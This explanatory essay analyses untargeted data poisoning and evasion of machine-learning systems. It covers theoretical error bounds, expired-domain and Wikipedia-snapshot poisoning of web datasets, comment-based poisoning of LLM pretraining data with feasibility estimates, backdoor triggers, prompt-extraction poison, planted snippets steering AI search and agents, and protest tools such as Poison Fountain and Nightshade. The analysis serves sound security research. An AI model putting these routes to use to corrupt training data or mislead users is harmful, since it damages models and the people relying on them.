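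Suppose the developers want a guarantee that the trained function will be wrong on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs, whatever those inputs look like. Kearns and Li proved, under a mild condition on the family of functions, that no learning algorithm can give this guarantee unless

$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

More data or more computing power doesn't help. The proof describes two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. A simplified version for a spam filter runs as follows. (Kearns and Li treat the two classes as separate streams and use two ambiguous inputs instead of one.)

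Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all mail consists of invoices, and everything else is easy to classify. In world A invoices are spam, and in world B they are legitimate. In either world, whenever the adversary gets to supply an example, he supplies an invoice with the wrong label. The learner then receives correctly labelled invoices at a rate of $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ and wrongly labelled ones at a rate of $\eta$. If the two rates are equal, the training data look the same in both worlds and the learner can only guess. A wrong guess makes the filter misclassify every invoice, which is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all mail. The rates are equal when

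$$(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon = \eta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varepsilon = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

For a malicious error rate of 10 percent, this gives 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11.1 percent. Invoices make up 11.1 percent of the genuine mail, and the adversary overwrites a tenth of all examples. In both worlds, the training data is then 10 percent correctly labelled invoices, 10 percent wrongly labelled invoices and 80 percent other mail. Training on such data cannot guarantee a filter with an error below 11.1 percent. Developers who want an error of at most 10 percent can tolerate a malicious error rate of no more than 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1 percent.

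The adversary here has the untargeted aim of raising overall error, but he concentrates his wrong labels on one kind of message. If he spread them evenly over all the mail, genuine labels would outnumber them nine to one for every kind of message, and the model would learn the genuine labels.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the mail contains an ambiguous group of the right size. The same adversary may achieve less where the classes are easy to separate. However, the bound applies to the best possible learner, and real learners can be far more fragile. At a malicious error rate of 1 percent, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is also about 1 percent, but the same share of dictionary emails was enough to make SpamBayes unusable.

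Kearns and Li also found that learners that see only one class of examples tolerate much less malicious error. If a rule requires several conditions on $n$ yes-or-no features to hold at once, a learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate a malicious error rate of less than $\varepsilon/(n-1)$. With 100 features and a permitted error $\varepsilon$ of 10 percent, that is about 0.1 percent. Detectors that train only on supposedly normal activity are in a similar position.

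*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who can corrupt only randomly selected training examples with one who sees the whole training set and then picks which examples to corrupt. For learners that don't randomise their predictions, the lowest achievable error is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ with random selection and $2\eta$ when the adversary chooses, where $\eta$ is the corruption rate. At a rate of 10 percent, these errors are 11.1 and 20 percent, so losing the choice reduces the damage by a little under half. If invoices make up 20 percent of the mail, for example, an adversary who can choose relabels half of them, and the learner can only guess how to classify invoices. An adversary who can't choose mostly overwrites messages that aren't invoices.

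That comparison ignores computing time. Blanc and colleagues show that if a fast learner can tolerate corruption at random positions for every distribution of inputs, then a fast learner can also tolerate corruption at positions the attacker chooses, with roughly the increase in error just described. This can fail for a learner that only has to handle one known distribution. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, a fast learner can solve some problems at a certain rate of corruption at random positions, but no fast learner reaches even 51 percent accuracy on them when the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, even if he corrupts only a thousandth as many. These problems are artificial. For learners that ignore contradictory examples (the same input with both labels), the tolerable rates differ by only a factor of about two.

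### When the attacker has to label correctly

The adversary with the invoices succeeds by attaching false labels, which many attackers cannot do. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) studies an attacker who must use correct labels. Training examples arrive one at a time, and each has an independent probability $p$ of being one he can replace. He may substitute any correctly labelled example that could genuinely occur, and might, for instance, send the same one repeatedly. He knows which examples have arrived so far but not which will come later. The paper calls such tampering "defensible" because the attacker can always claim that his examples came from the normal source.

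The main result is that an attacker who only wants a high overall error cannot prevent learning, for any $p$ below 1. This holds if some function in the family classifies every input correctly and any function that fits enough clean data is probably accurate. The examples he didn't touch are still a fair random sample, and his own examples are correctly labeled, so they can't rule out the right function. With 10,000 examples and $p = 0.9$, about 1,000 genuine examples remain, and the learner does about as well as it would with those alone. If the attacker can use false labels, controlling half the examples is enough to make the data useless.

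The dictionary attack also used correctly labelled emails, and it worked. The result above does not cover it because its emails look nothing like real ones, and because SpamBayes scores words separately instead of looking for a rule that fits every message. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open what happens when no function in the family is perfect, which is usually the case in practice.

An attacker who knows his target in advance can gain something against any learner that sometimes gets it wrong. At each open position he estimates how likely the finished model is to fail on the target if he uses a given example, and he favours examples that make failure likelier. Let $\mu$ be the probability, over random training sets, that the learner would have misclassified the target anyway. For a learner that doesn't use randomness, the guaranteed result simplifies to an error probability of about

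$$\mu' = \frac{\mu}{1 - p(1-\mu)}$$

If $\mu$ is 10 percent, an attacker with $p = 0.1$ raises it to at least 11 percent, and one with $p = 0.5$ raises it to at least 18 percent. This guaranteed gain is modest, never more than a factor of $1/(1-p)$, but it holds for every learner. An attack designed for a particular learner may do much better.

An untargeted attacker gets a similar gain from the same technique, which can raise the probability that training fails and produces a function with a high overall error. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning, describes this as degrading the learner's confidence, meaning its chance of success. If training would have failed 1 percent of the time, $p = 0.1$ raises that to about 1.1 percent.

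Correctly labeled examples are more dangerous as poison when the attacker can choose which training data to replace with them. Mahloujifar and colleagues give an example with 20 equally common inputs and an attacker who can alter 10 percent of the data. The attacker picks one input, which makes up 5 percent of the data, and replaces every occurrence with a copy of another input. However much data the learner collects, it can't learn the missing input's label and has to guess. An attacker who can alter only randomly selected examples can't do this, because he can't replace every occurrence of an input.

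Chance can also determine which suppliers of data the attacker corrupts. In *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2018), $m$ parties pool their training data and the attacker corrupts $k$ of them. If the corrupted parties are selected at random and the attacker can alter each of their items with probability $p$, then he can alter any given item in the pool with probability $pk/m$. For 5 hospitals out of 50 and $p = 0.5$, that is 5 percent. Although the items he can alter are clustered by party, he can still shift the outcome in his favour by an amount roughly proportional to $pk/m$.

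### Web pages that someone is sure to collect

Developers train large models on data from the web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can insert examples by publishing them. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker's data would reach the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could make sure it did. Both depended on knowing what people would download.

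The makers of some collections of captioned images published only lists of web addresses and captions, to avoid storing and distributing the images themselves. Some of the addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed, and anyone who bought one of these domains could supply different images to everyone who downloaded the collection afterwards. In 2023, buying enough domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, would have cost $60. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains for each of ten collections, served no images from them, and counted over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

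The buyer of a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. He can still make a targeted attack, because the list has so many captions that he can look for ones that already suit his purpose. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a local copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the total, and training a model to match images with text. The model assigned a chosen image to the attacker's class in 60 percent of attempts. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, worked over 90 percent of the time.

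The other way relied on timing. Wikipedia regularly publishes a full copy of the encyclopedia, and developers train on these copies. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy for good. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could have got bad edits into 6.5 percent of English articles, and a median of 8.2 percent in the other languages they studied. Bans and limits on editing speed would have reduced these figures.

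Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out the first attack. The makers of six collections have since published cryptographic fingerprints of their images, so that downloading software can reject any that have changed. This check also rejects images that website owners have resized or re-encoded for innocent reasons. Of 2.9 million images from one older collection that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

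### Web pages that may never reach a training set

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues take away the attacker's knowledge of what developers will collect. Their attacker posts comments on other people's web pages. He doesn't know which pages a developer's software will visit, or which of those will survive filtering. The data in question are for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Graf and colleagues estimate the attacker's chances with an analysis they call HalfLife, which multiplies three probabilities:

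$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured})$$

For the first, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 percent. For the second, they replaced real comments in stored pages with test comments averaging 37.5 words, then ran software that extracts plain text. In 71.9 percent of cases the comment was still there. For the third, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set. Simple rules about such things as length and repetition let through 28.8 percent of the pages, a language filter 40.4 percent of the remainder, and a quality filter 47.1 percent of what was left, which makes 5.5 percent overall. The product is

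$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13 percent. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set, the number with which other researchers planted a backdoor, would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They also point out that 0.13 percent of documents would be more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent, though the attacker would have to try every page in the archive to get that far.

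The estimate is probably too high for the average attacker. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live websites, and they note that defences against bots may not be visible in a stored page. In a separate count, they found that only about 23 percent of pages with comments let people post without an account. For an attacker without accounts, that would lower the estimate from 0.13 percent to about 0.03 percent. The figure also depends on one set of filters and one archive, and the largest AI companies may use others. The analysis is still useful for ruling out routes that would not work. For example, an attacker can pay to place text on other people's pages through advertisements, but Graf and colleagues looked at over a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements, because the archive stores pages before their advertisements load.

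Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this rewriting on four kinds of poison. Text meant to make a model fail, which consisted of a question with a trigger followed by random characters, survived in 1.2 percent of documents. Text meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived in 1.0 percent. Harmful answers to harmful requests survived in 70 percent, but the trigger meant to elicit them survived in only 6.7 percent. Claims that one company or its product is better than a rival survived in 65.3 percent. Rewriting therefore removes nearly all of the crudest attempts at general damage but leaves about two-thirds of the claims meant to bias a model's answers, because those claims look like ordinary prose.

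To see whether such claims affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on web text mixed with claims favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the model found a statement favouring the attacker's choice more probable than the same statement with the names swapped. They did this before and after instruction tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of helpful answers. The results for the largest model were:

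| Poison as a share of training text | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The poison had a clear effect before instruction tuning, though using a hundred times as much added only about eight points. Instruction tuning, which contained no poison, removed most of the effect. It removed less in the smallest model, where an increase of 18.6 points at the highest dose fell to 7.4. These results come from claims formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily spot. Claims without the user and assistant labels were just as effective before tuning, but after tuning they had no effect on the largest model. Each score uses only 20 test pairs for each of three pairs of rivals, so the two or three points that remain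 are weak evidence of a lasting effect.

Even a dose of 0.001 percent amounts to some 10,000 comments for the largest model, which trained on roughly 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At an inclusion rate of 0.13 percent, the attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to get that many included. A larger model would require more attempts if the effect depends on the poison's share of the text.

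Some opponents of AI already publish material for crawlers without knowing who will collect it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools that do this. Two are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and the third serves text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl contained 564 documents from these sources, and one tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a published training set. In tests, 93.6 percent of the faulty code passed public filters, compared with 95.0 percent of genuine code. Only 16.4 percent of the tarpit text passed, but a trivial formatting change raised this to 91.9 percent. The tools' operators have taken Graf and colleagues' gamble in practice. Some of their material has reached a training set, but a single page in a set of that size is very unlikely to harm a model.

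### Does weak control force an untargeted aim?

An attacker with little control over the training data can often still choose a target, and may achieve more with the same data by doing so. In theory, if he supplies 0.00025 percent of the examples, the best possible learner can keep its overall error to about 0.00025 percent. Carlini and colleagues changed a model's answer for one image by poisoning no more than that share of the data. Real learners, such as SpamBayes, do worse than the theoretical best, but the amount of poison needed for general damage still usually grows with the amount of damage.

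An untargeted aim takes less knowledge and effort. The attacker doesn't have to know the image, search for suitable captions or get hold of particular pages. Weak control makes an untargeted aim more attractive mainly when the attacker also lacks this knowledge, since even someone who posts comments blindly can choose what the comments are about.

An attacker who can't alter later inputs can't use the usual kind of backdoor. A trigger that users supply themselves is a partial exception. Graf and colleagues mention an attacker who wants a model to answer with nonsense whenever certain phrases come up, so that nobody gets useful answers on those topics. This attacker doesn't need access to anyone's input but can't choose whose questions trigger the attack, so it is indiscriminate among users who ask about those topics.

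| What the attacker controls | One chosen input or subject | Inputs in general |
|---|---|---|
| A few whole examples of one class (spam filter) | Possible if he can guess much of the input | Possible |
| Slight changes to many examples (network traffic) | Possible against one route | Possible in principle |
| Random examples, with any label | Possible if the input is rare enough for false labels to match the true ones | Possible, with an error floor of $\eta/(1-\eta)$ |
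| Random examples, with correct labels only | Small guaranteed gain if the learner sometimes errs on the input | Cannot prevent learning if a perfect rule exists |
| Images at known web addresses, with fixed captions | Possible if suitable captions exist | Likely to need far more images |
| Comments on pages that developers may not collect | Can shift a model's preferences, mostly before instruction tuning | Rewriting removes nearly all garbled text |
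| Training data and the later input | Backdoor on any input he can alter | Only inputs that carry the trigger |

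## Why would an attacker who could pick a target want general damage instead?

An attacker who knows exactly what his victims will receive may still gain nothing from causing a single chosen error. A vendor who wants customers to lose faith in a rival's product, for instance, needs it to give more than one wrong answer, and it hardly matters which answers are wrong as long as customers notice. Four motives for general damage come up repeatedly: getting a filter switched off, hurting a competitor, protesting against AI companies, and making one's own work useless for training. The evidence for these motives is uneven, and much of it shows only that people have tried.

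### Getting the filter switched off

A spammer makes money when people see his advertisements. If he disguises one message to get it past a filter, he has to start again with the next. One purpose of the dictionary attack is to make the victim give up on the filter altogether, so that everything the spammer sends will arrive, including advertisements he hasn't written yet.

An attacker who wants the victim to give up on a model gains little from moderate damage, because she may keep using it. Suppose she receives 40 spam messages and 20 real ones a day, and her filter catches all the spam but also loses 36 percent of the real mail, the error rate that Nelson and colleagues produced with 101 attack emails. She misses about seven real messages a day but avoids deleting 40 spam messages by hand. She is better off without the filter if losing a real message is worse than deleting about six pieces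 of spam, as it surely is for most people. If the filter loses only 1 percent of her real mail, she misses one real message for every 200 pieces of spam she avoids deleting, so she might well keep it.

The spammer also pays for the whole attack himself, even though every other spammer's mail gets through too once the filter is off.

On a large mail service, the operator is unlikely to turn the filter off, and attackers seem to want something else. Bursztein (2018), the head of Google's anti-abuse research, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most common poisoning attack his team saw was "model skewing", in which attackers pollute the training data to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects. Spammers did this to Gmail by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. They needed the filter to keep running, but more leniently. On Barreno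 and colleagues' axes, this is an indiscriminate integrity attack, since it helps any message that resembles the ones they reported. It is good evidence that untargeted poisoners exist, but not that they want filters switched off, a plausible motive that still lacks a well-documented case.

### Hurting a competitor

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns antivirus software. In August 2015 Reuters reported that, according to two former employees, the Moscow security firm Kaspersky Lab had spent years tricking rivals' products into treating harmless files as malicious. In iTnews' copy of the story, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They said the co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller firms he thought were copying his software. According to Dark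 Reading's account of the Reuters story, the attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013.

According to Krebs on Security (2015), Kaspersky staff allegedly studied how rivals' software detected viruses to work out what would make it flag a good file. Antivirus firms also shared information about malware, so a firm that accepted another's verdict without checking it would repeat the mistake. A Microsoft researcher recalled that customers complained in 2013 about the company's antivirus program quarantining printer files. Microsoft found that the program was wrongly flagging thousands of harmless files, according to BGR's *World's Top Antivirus Firm Accused Of Sabotaging Microsoft And Other Rivals*.

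Eugene Kaspersky called the story "complete BS". Kaspersky Lab (2015) formally replied that an unknown party had uploaded bad files in 2012 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products, and that the resulting false alarms had affected Kaspersky too. Vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss who might want to do this, but Kaspersky said the culprit was still unknown two years later. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security that both firms had experimented with ways to expose vendors who trusted shared data without checking it.

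Both sides therefore agree that somebody caused false alarms on purpose, but disagree about who did it. If the aim was to discredit rivals, the attacker had chosen his victims but didn't need to choose particular files, since any harmless file would do if enough customers had it. The case is only an analogy for poisoning a learned model. The false alarms may have spread because firms copied one another's verdicts, without any model learning from bad data.

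Companies that try to influence chatbots usually want a particular answer. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had spammed a Reddit community for "biohackers" to manipulate what the two services tell people. A peptide seller would gain nothing by making a chatbot too broken to use, because it wants the chatbot to mention its products. General damage makes commercial sense mainly when the attacker sells a rival to the damaged product and customers can easily switch.

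### Protest: Poison Fountain

Some opponents of AI want to make the models worse. Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The organisers say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. An unnamed insider told *The Register* that the technology had already spread too far to stop, and that "what's left is weapons". The insider is also the only source given for the claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

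People who consider AI dangerous in general have little reason to target a single input, because they would consider a model that mislabels one photograph just as dangerous as before.

Poison Fountain distributes code with deliberate bugs, and text that reads like technical documentation but contains errors. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 samples in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. They found at least one defect in 68 percent, most often broken logic. One program wrote out an empty value precisely when it had data to write, and one news item described a baseball team that doesn't exist. They found no defect in the other 32 percent, so about a third of the poison may be harmless.

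Poison Fountain's uptake on Reddit looks small. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts, dating from November 2022 to June 2026, from 25 communities devoted to AI or to arguments about it. They found 3,312 posts that proposed or discussed a concrete action against AI, of which 151, or 4.6 percent, concerned data poisoning. (That count leaves out most posts about Nightshade, an image tool discussed below.) Only 64 named Poison Fountain. The project is active, but much of the activity comes from its developer, who announced 11 new versions between February and June, runs a Reddit community for the project and wrote more than half of the posts there.

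Common Crawl captured Poison Fountain's own feed 14 times in the first half of 2026, a tiny number for an archive of billions of pages. This may be an undercount, because other websites can pass the same material to crawlers, and researchers can't search for a fixed text when the service writes something new for every request. Zhang and colleagues were able to check only one independent site, and it did not appear in the archive.

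Nobody has yet shown that Poison Fountain has harmed a trained model. Zhang and colleagues did not train one on its output. They found the tarpit page in FineWeb, but they could not have found Poison Fountain's output there because FineWeb's data ended in June 2025, before the project existed. Nearly all the faulty code passed public filters, but those filters are used for a training set built from code repositories, and Poison Fountain mostly serves its code to web crawlers. To get the code into that training set, someone would first have to upload it to a repository, which at least one other tool does automatically.

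### Protest: false news for chatbots

The Reddit community r/poisonai, which some reports call r/poison, also dates from January 2026. It had 45,000 subscribers according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, and 46,000 in August according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members post absurd made-up news, such as a story that American food regulators ruled that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. According to Tom's Guide, they want to show how readily AI models present falsehoods as fact.

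That aim is more modest than Poison Fountain's, and a single success can achieve it. Members post many falsehoods and presumably don't mind which one a chatbot repeats, just as the intruder with a hundred exploits needs only one to work.

Members of r/poisonai succeeded in June 2026, when the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. They had made up the story, and a site called WKNA49 published it as news. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry whose summary is AI-generated, attributes the error to poisoned training data. The details in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) suggest that the feature instead drew on the WKNA49 article when it answered, because the false answer cited that article as a source, next to an unrelated ABC News report.

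When a user asks a search assistant a question, the software usually looks up web pages and gives their text to a trained model, which writes an answer. A false page can change the answer without changing the model. This is closer to evasion than to poisoning, because the page is part of the model's input at test time. Poisoning would require the page to enter the training data of a new model, and any effect would then remain in that model even if the page disappeared.

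The timing suggests that the falsehood was not stored in the model's parameters. The fake article gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death, and the database dates the incident to 25 June. Eighteen days is very little time to train and release a new model. DuckDuckGo then said that someone had "deliberately tricked" its assistant, and it fixed the result. Such a quick repair would also be surprising if the falsehood were in the parameters.

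In a clearer example, a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page about a fictitious hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters, and leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Schneier on Security's post about the episode, *Poisoning AI Training Data*, uses the same misleading label, since the chatbots almost certainly read the page when someone asked rather than during training. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* also concerns what a system reads while answering. In it, a researcher named Triedman describes getting AI agents to output spam or scam content "pretty consistently" with short planted snippets.

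The DuckDuckGo case therefore shows that r/poisonai can fool a search assistant, but there is so far no evidence that the community has changed a trained model. Its posts may also work poorly as poison because they are easy to recognise as jokes. Reddit told AdNews it had taken no action against the community because "it is clearly satire".

### Owners who spoil their own work

An artist or photographer may want to publish pictures without letting anyone train a model on them. They can alter every picture slightly before publishing it, so that a model trained on the altered pictures does badly on ordinary ones. Researchers call such pictures unlearnable examples.

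A common method is to plant a shortcut. Suppose a photographer adds one faint pattern to all her pictures of cats and another to all her pictures of dogs. The labels are correct, and people still see cats and dogs. But the patterns are easier to tell apart than the animals, so a model trained on the pictures learns the patterns and little else. It then fails on new photographs, which don't contain the patterns.

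Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set this problem beside the ordinary untargeted one. An attacker who adds poisoned points $D_p$ to someone else's clean training data $D_{tr}$ wants

$$\max_{D_p} L(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{where} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_w L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $w_*$ are the parameters that the developer ends up with, and $D_v$ is a set of clean examples for measuring the damage. The owner of a data set has the same goal, but changes what the developer trains on:

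$$\max_{D_p} L(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{where} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_w L(D_p,\, w)$$

The owner's $D_p$ contains her own examples with a small, bounded change to each, and the clean data has disappeared from the training step.

The owner can alter every example that she publishes, but an attacker who adds points to a clean data set can only ever control part of it. If he adds $\varepsilon$ times as many points as the clean set contains, his share of the total is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Adding 3 percent gives him 2.9 percent of the total, and even doubling the data set leaves half of it clean.

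Her advantage disappears if the developer has other data. Suppose the developer mixes 1,000 of her altered photographs with 9,000 clean ones from elsewhere. The patterns she added don't help to classify the clean photographs, so the model still has to learn what cats look like. It will probably do about as well as a model trained on the 9,000 alone. She has kept her own photographs from helping the model without making the others less useful, which may be all she wanted, but an attacker who hoped to damage the model would have failed.

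Lu and colleagues consider the owner's setting less realistic as an attack, because an outsider would have to break into the developer's database to alter all of its data. They accept that the setting may suit people who want to keep their data from being used, but cite Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' (2022) criticism that this kind of protection gives "a false sense of security". The protection can fail later because the owner has to choose it when she publishes and can't recall the copies afterwards, while a developer can keep the pictures until someone invents a model that ignores the alteration or a program that removes it. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, adds that the artist commits to one tool, while the person who wants to copy her style can try many ways around it.

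Researchers have since found ways to defeat these protections. A 2025 paper by Hönig and colleagues showed that simple processing, such as enlarging an image, can defeat tools that protect artists' styles. LightShed, a program another group presented the same year, detects images altered by Nightshade with over 99 percent accuracy and removes the alteration. Few people on Reddit seem to bother with this. In communities that support or debate AI, Zhang and colleagues found only 31 posts that mentioned removing or bypassing such protections or training on protected images. Of these, 14 reported a removal tool, removal code or a test in which the protection failed. These counts are little evidence of what large developers do, since they have no need to discuss the subject on Reddit.

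### Does Nightshade count as untargeted?

Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, is much more popular than Poison Fountain. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024, and 465 of the posts that Zhang and colleagues studied named it as a tool against AI.

Nightshade, often described as protection for artists, works by damaging the model. An artist alters a picture of a dog so that a model in training picks up features of a cat, while the caption still says "dog". After training on enough such pictures, the model draws cats when people ask for dogs. Zhang and colleagues, summarizing the original research, report that fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. Unlike unlearnable examples, Nightshade is meant to work among many clean images. It can do so because only a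 small part of a large training set concerns any one subject.

In the notation of Jagielski and colleagues, $\mathcal{D}_{targ}$ contains every request for a dog and $\mathcal{D}_{clean}$ contains the rest, so a single use of Nightshade resembles a subpopulation attack. The artist chooses the subject but has no particular user or request in mind. The attack is also error-specific, because requests for a dog produce cats specifically.

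When many artists use the program on different subjects, the combined effect can be untargeted even though each artist chose a subject. In the original paper, Shan and colleagues reported that a moderate number of these attacks could damage a model so broadly that it no longer produced meaningful images. The download figures can't establish whether this has happened to any commercial model, because they don't show how many people published altered pictures or how many of those pictures reached a training set with the alteration intact.

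### What practitioners and incident records can tell us

Surveys of people who build these systems offer mixed support for the idea that untargeted attackers are realistic. When Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020, more of them named poisoning than any other attack as the one that would hurt them most. But their answers show what they feared, and "poisoning" also covers targeted attacks. Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that researchers often assume the attacker has more information than real systems would provide.

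Some attackers choose a broad aim because they don't know what inputs the model will receive, as with the dictionary attack, but the stronger untargeted attacks in the literature also need a lot of information. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the training data, the model's design and the training procedure. They describe existing attacks that use only the training data as weak against deep networks. Bursztein's report from Google is better evidence than either survey because it describes attacks that the team observed.

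Incident records are a poor guide to how often untargeted poisoning succeeds. The AI Incident Database relies on public reports, and its entry on the rabies story is based on three articles. The press covers a search engine that announces a president's death, but not a two-point drop in a classifier's accuracy. The classifier's developers may blame a bad batch of data and retrain the model without checking for tampering. If they do discover tampering, they may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Companies that run commercial crawlers don't publish the data they collect, so outsiders can't check it for poison.

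A targeted attack can leave a specific, suspicious error. General damage looks much like ordinary bad luck, so incident records probably miss more of it than they do of targeted attacks. The records also overcount poisoning when they include a false web page as a case of data poisoning, so a tally of "poisoning incidents" could rise quickly without any model being poisoned. The evidence supports the claim that people attempt untargeted poisoning, with Gmail's spammers and Poison Fountain as the clearest examples, but gives little idea of how often they succeed.

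### Should protest and self-protection count as attacks?

Security researchers have a practical reason to call all of this an attack. A threat model covers a person's goals, knowledge and capabilities, but not whether those goals are justified. A developer's filter has to deal with the same faulty document whether a protester or a criminal wrote it. Poison Fountain's organisers themselves use the language of weapons.

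Others object that the word misplaces the blame. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, suggests that artists' use of poisoning may be better seen as a response to an intrusion on their moral rights. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares poisoning with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat and with hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. The hotel workers are the closer comparison, because Parks acted openly, whereas poison stops working once a developer recognises it.

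It seems fairer to judge these practices by who bears the harm. When a photographer alters her own pictures, she mainly harms someone who took them for training, by leaving them with fewer useful pictures. Even some supporters of AI appear to accept this. Zhang and colleagues found 14 posts in pro-AI communities that criticised cloaking, poisoning or crawler traps. None objected in principle to using these techniques, and two said that artists were free to use them.

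Faulty code is harder to defend on these grounds. If the poisoning worked, it would harm people who run the programs a model writes for them, most of whom had no part in collecting the data. False news can mislead people directly, as the rabies story might have done once WKNA49 printed it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of such collateral damage, noting that chatbots already repeat nonsense too often.

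Wilkowski has a different reason to doubt that these methods amount to resistance. He thinks the threat to creative workers is that AI tools keep getting better, and protecting one artist's pictures does nothing to stop that. An effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some of its most critical applications, and errors in those applications would do bystanders the most harm.

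## Why do attacks at test time often settle for any error on any input?

Poisoning has no effect until someone retrains the model. A spammer who wants results today can alter his own messages instead. He has thousands to send and loses little if one is blocked, so he cares how many get through, not which ones.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, put this attitude into a formula. In slightly simplified form, their spammer tries to maximise

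$$\sum_{x} P(x)\,\big[\,G(x') - W(x, x')\,\big]$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often he sends message $x$, $x'$ is the altered version, $G(x')$ is what he gains if the filter lets it through, and $W(x,x')$ is what the alterations cost him. The sum runs over all his messages, so he can make up a loss on one with a gain on another. For each blocked message, he looks for the cheapest alteration that would get it past the filter, and makes it only if it costs less than he would gain. He sends the other blocked messages unaltered and accepts that they won't get through.

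In an experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, an ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The legitimate mail came from a linguistics mailing list, which has a distinctive vocabulary, so the result may exaggerate how easy evasion is. A filter designed to expect the added words missed only 93, but the spammer didn't know it was in use. When both sides kept adapting, the best words to add kept changing. Once spammers had used a word heavily, it became a sign of spam, so they dropped it, and then it became a sign of legitimate mail again.

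That spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered one who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. If $a(x)$ is the cost to him of sending message $x$, and $c(x) = 0$ means that the filter lets it through, he wants

$$\min_{x:\, c(x)=0} a(x)$$

A spammer has an ideal sales pitch, and every change makes it less effective. Lowd and Meek assume he already has one message that passes the filter, so he needs tests only to find one closer to that pitch. For filters that add up a weight for each word, they proved that he can find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a manageable number of tests. Yet it can be computationally intractable to work out whether a given word affects the filter's decisions at all. A spammer who will accept a fairly good message therefore doesn't have to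 understand the filter.

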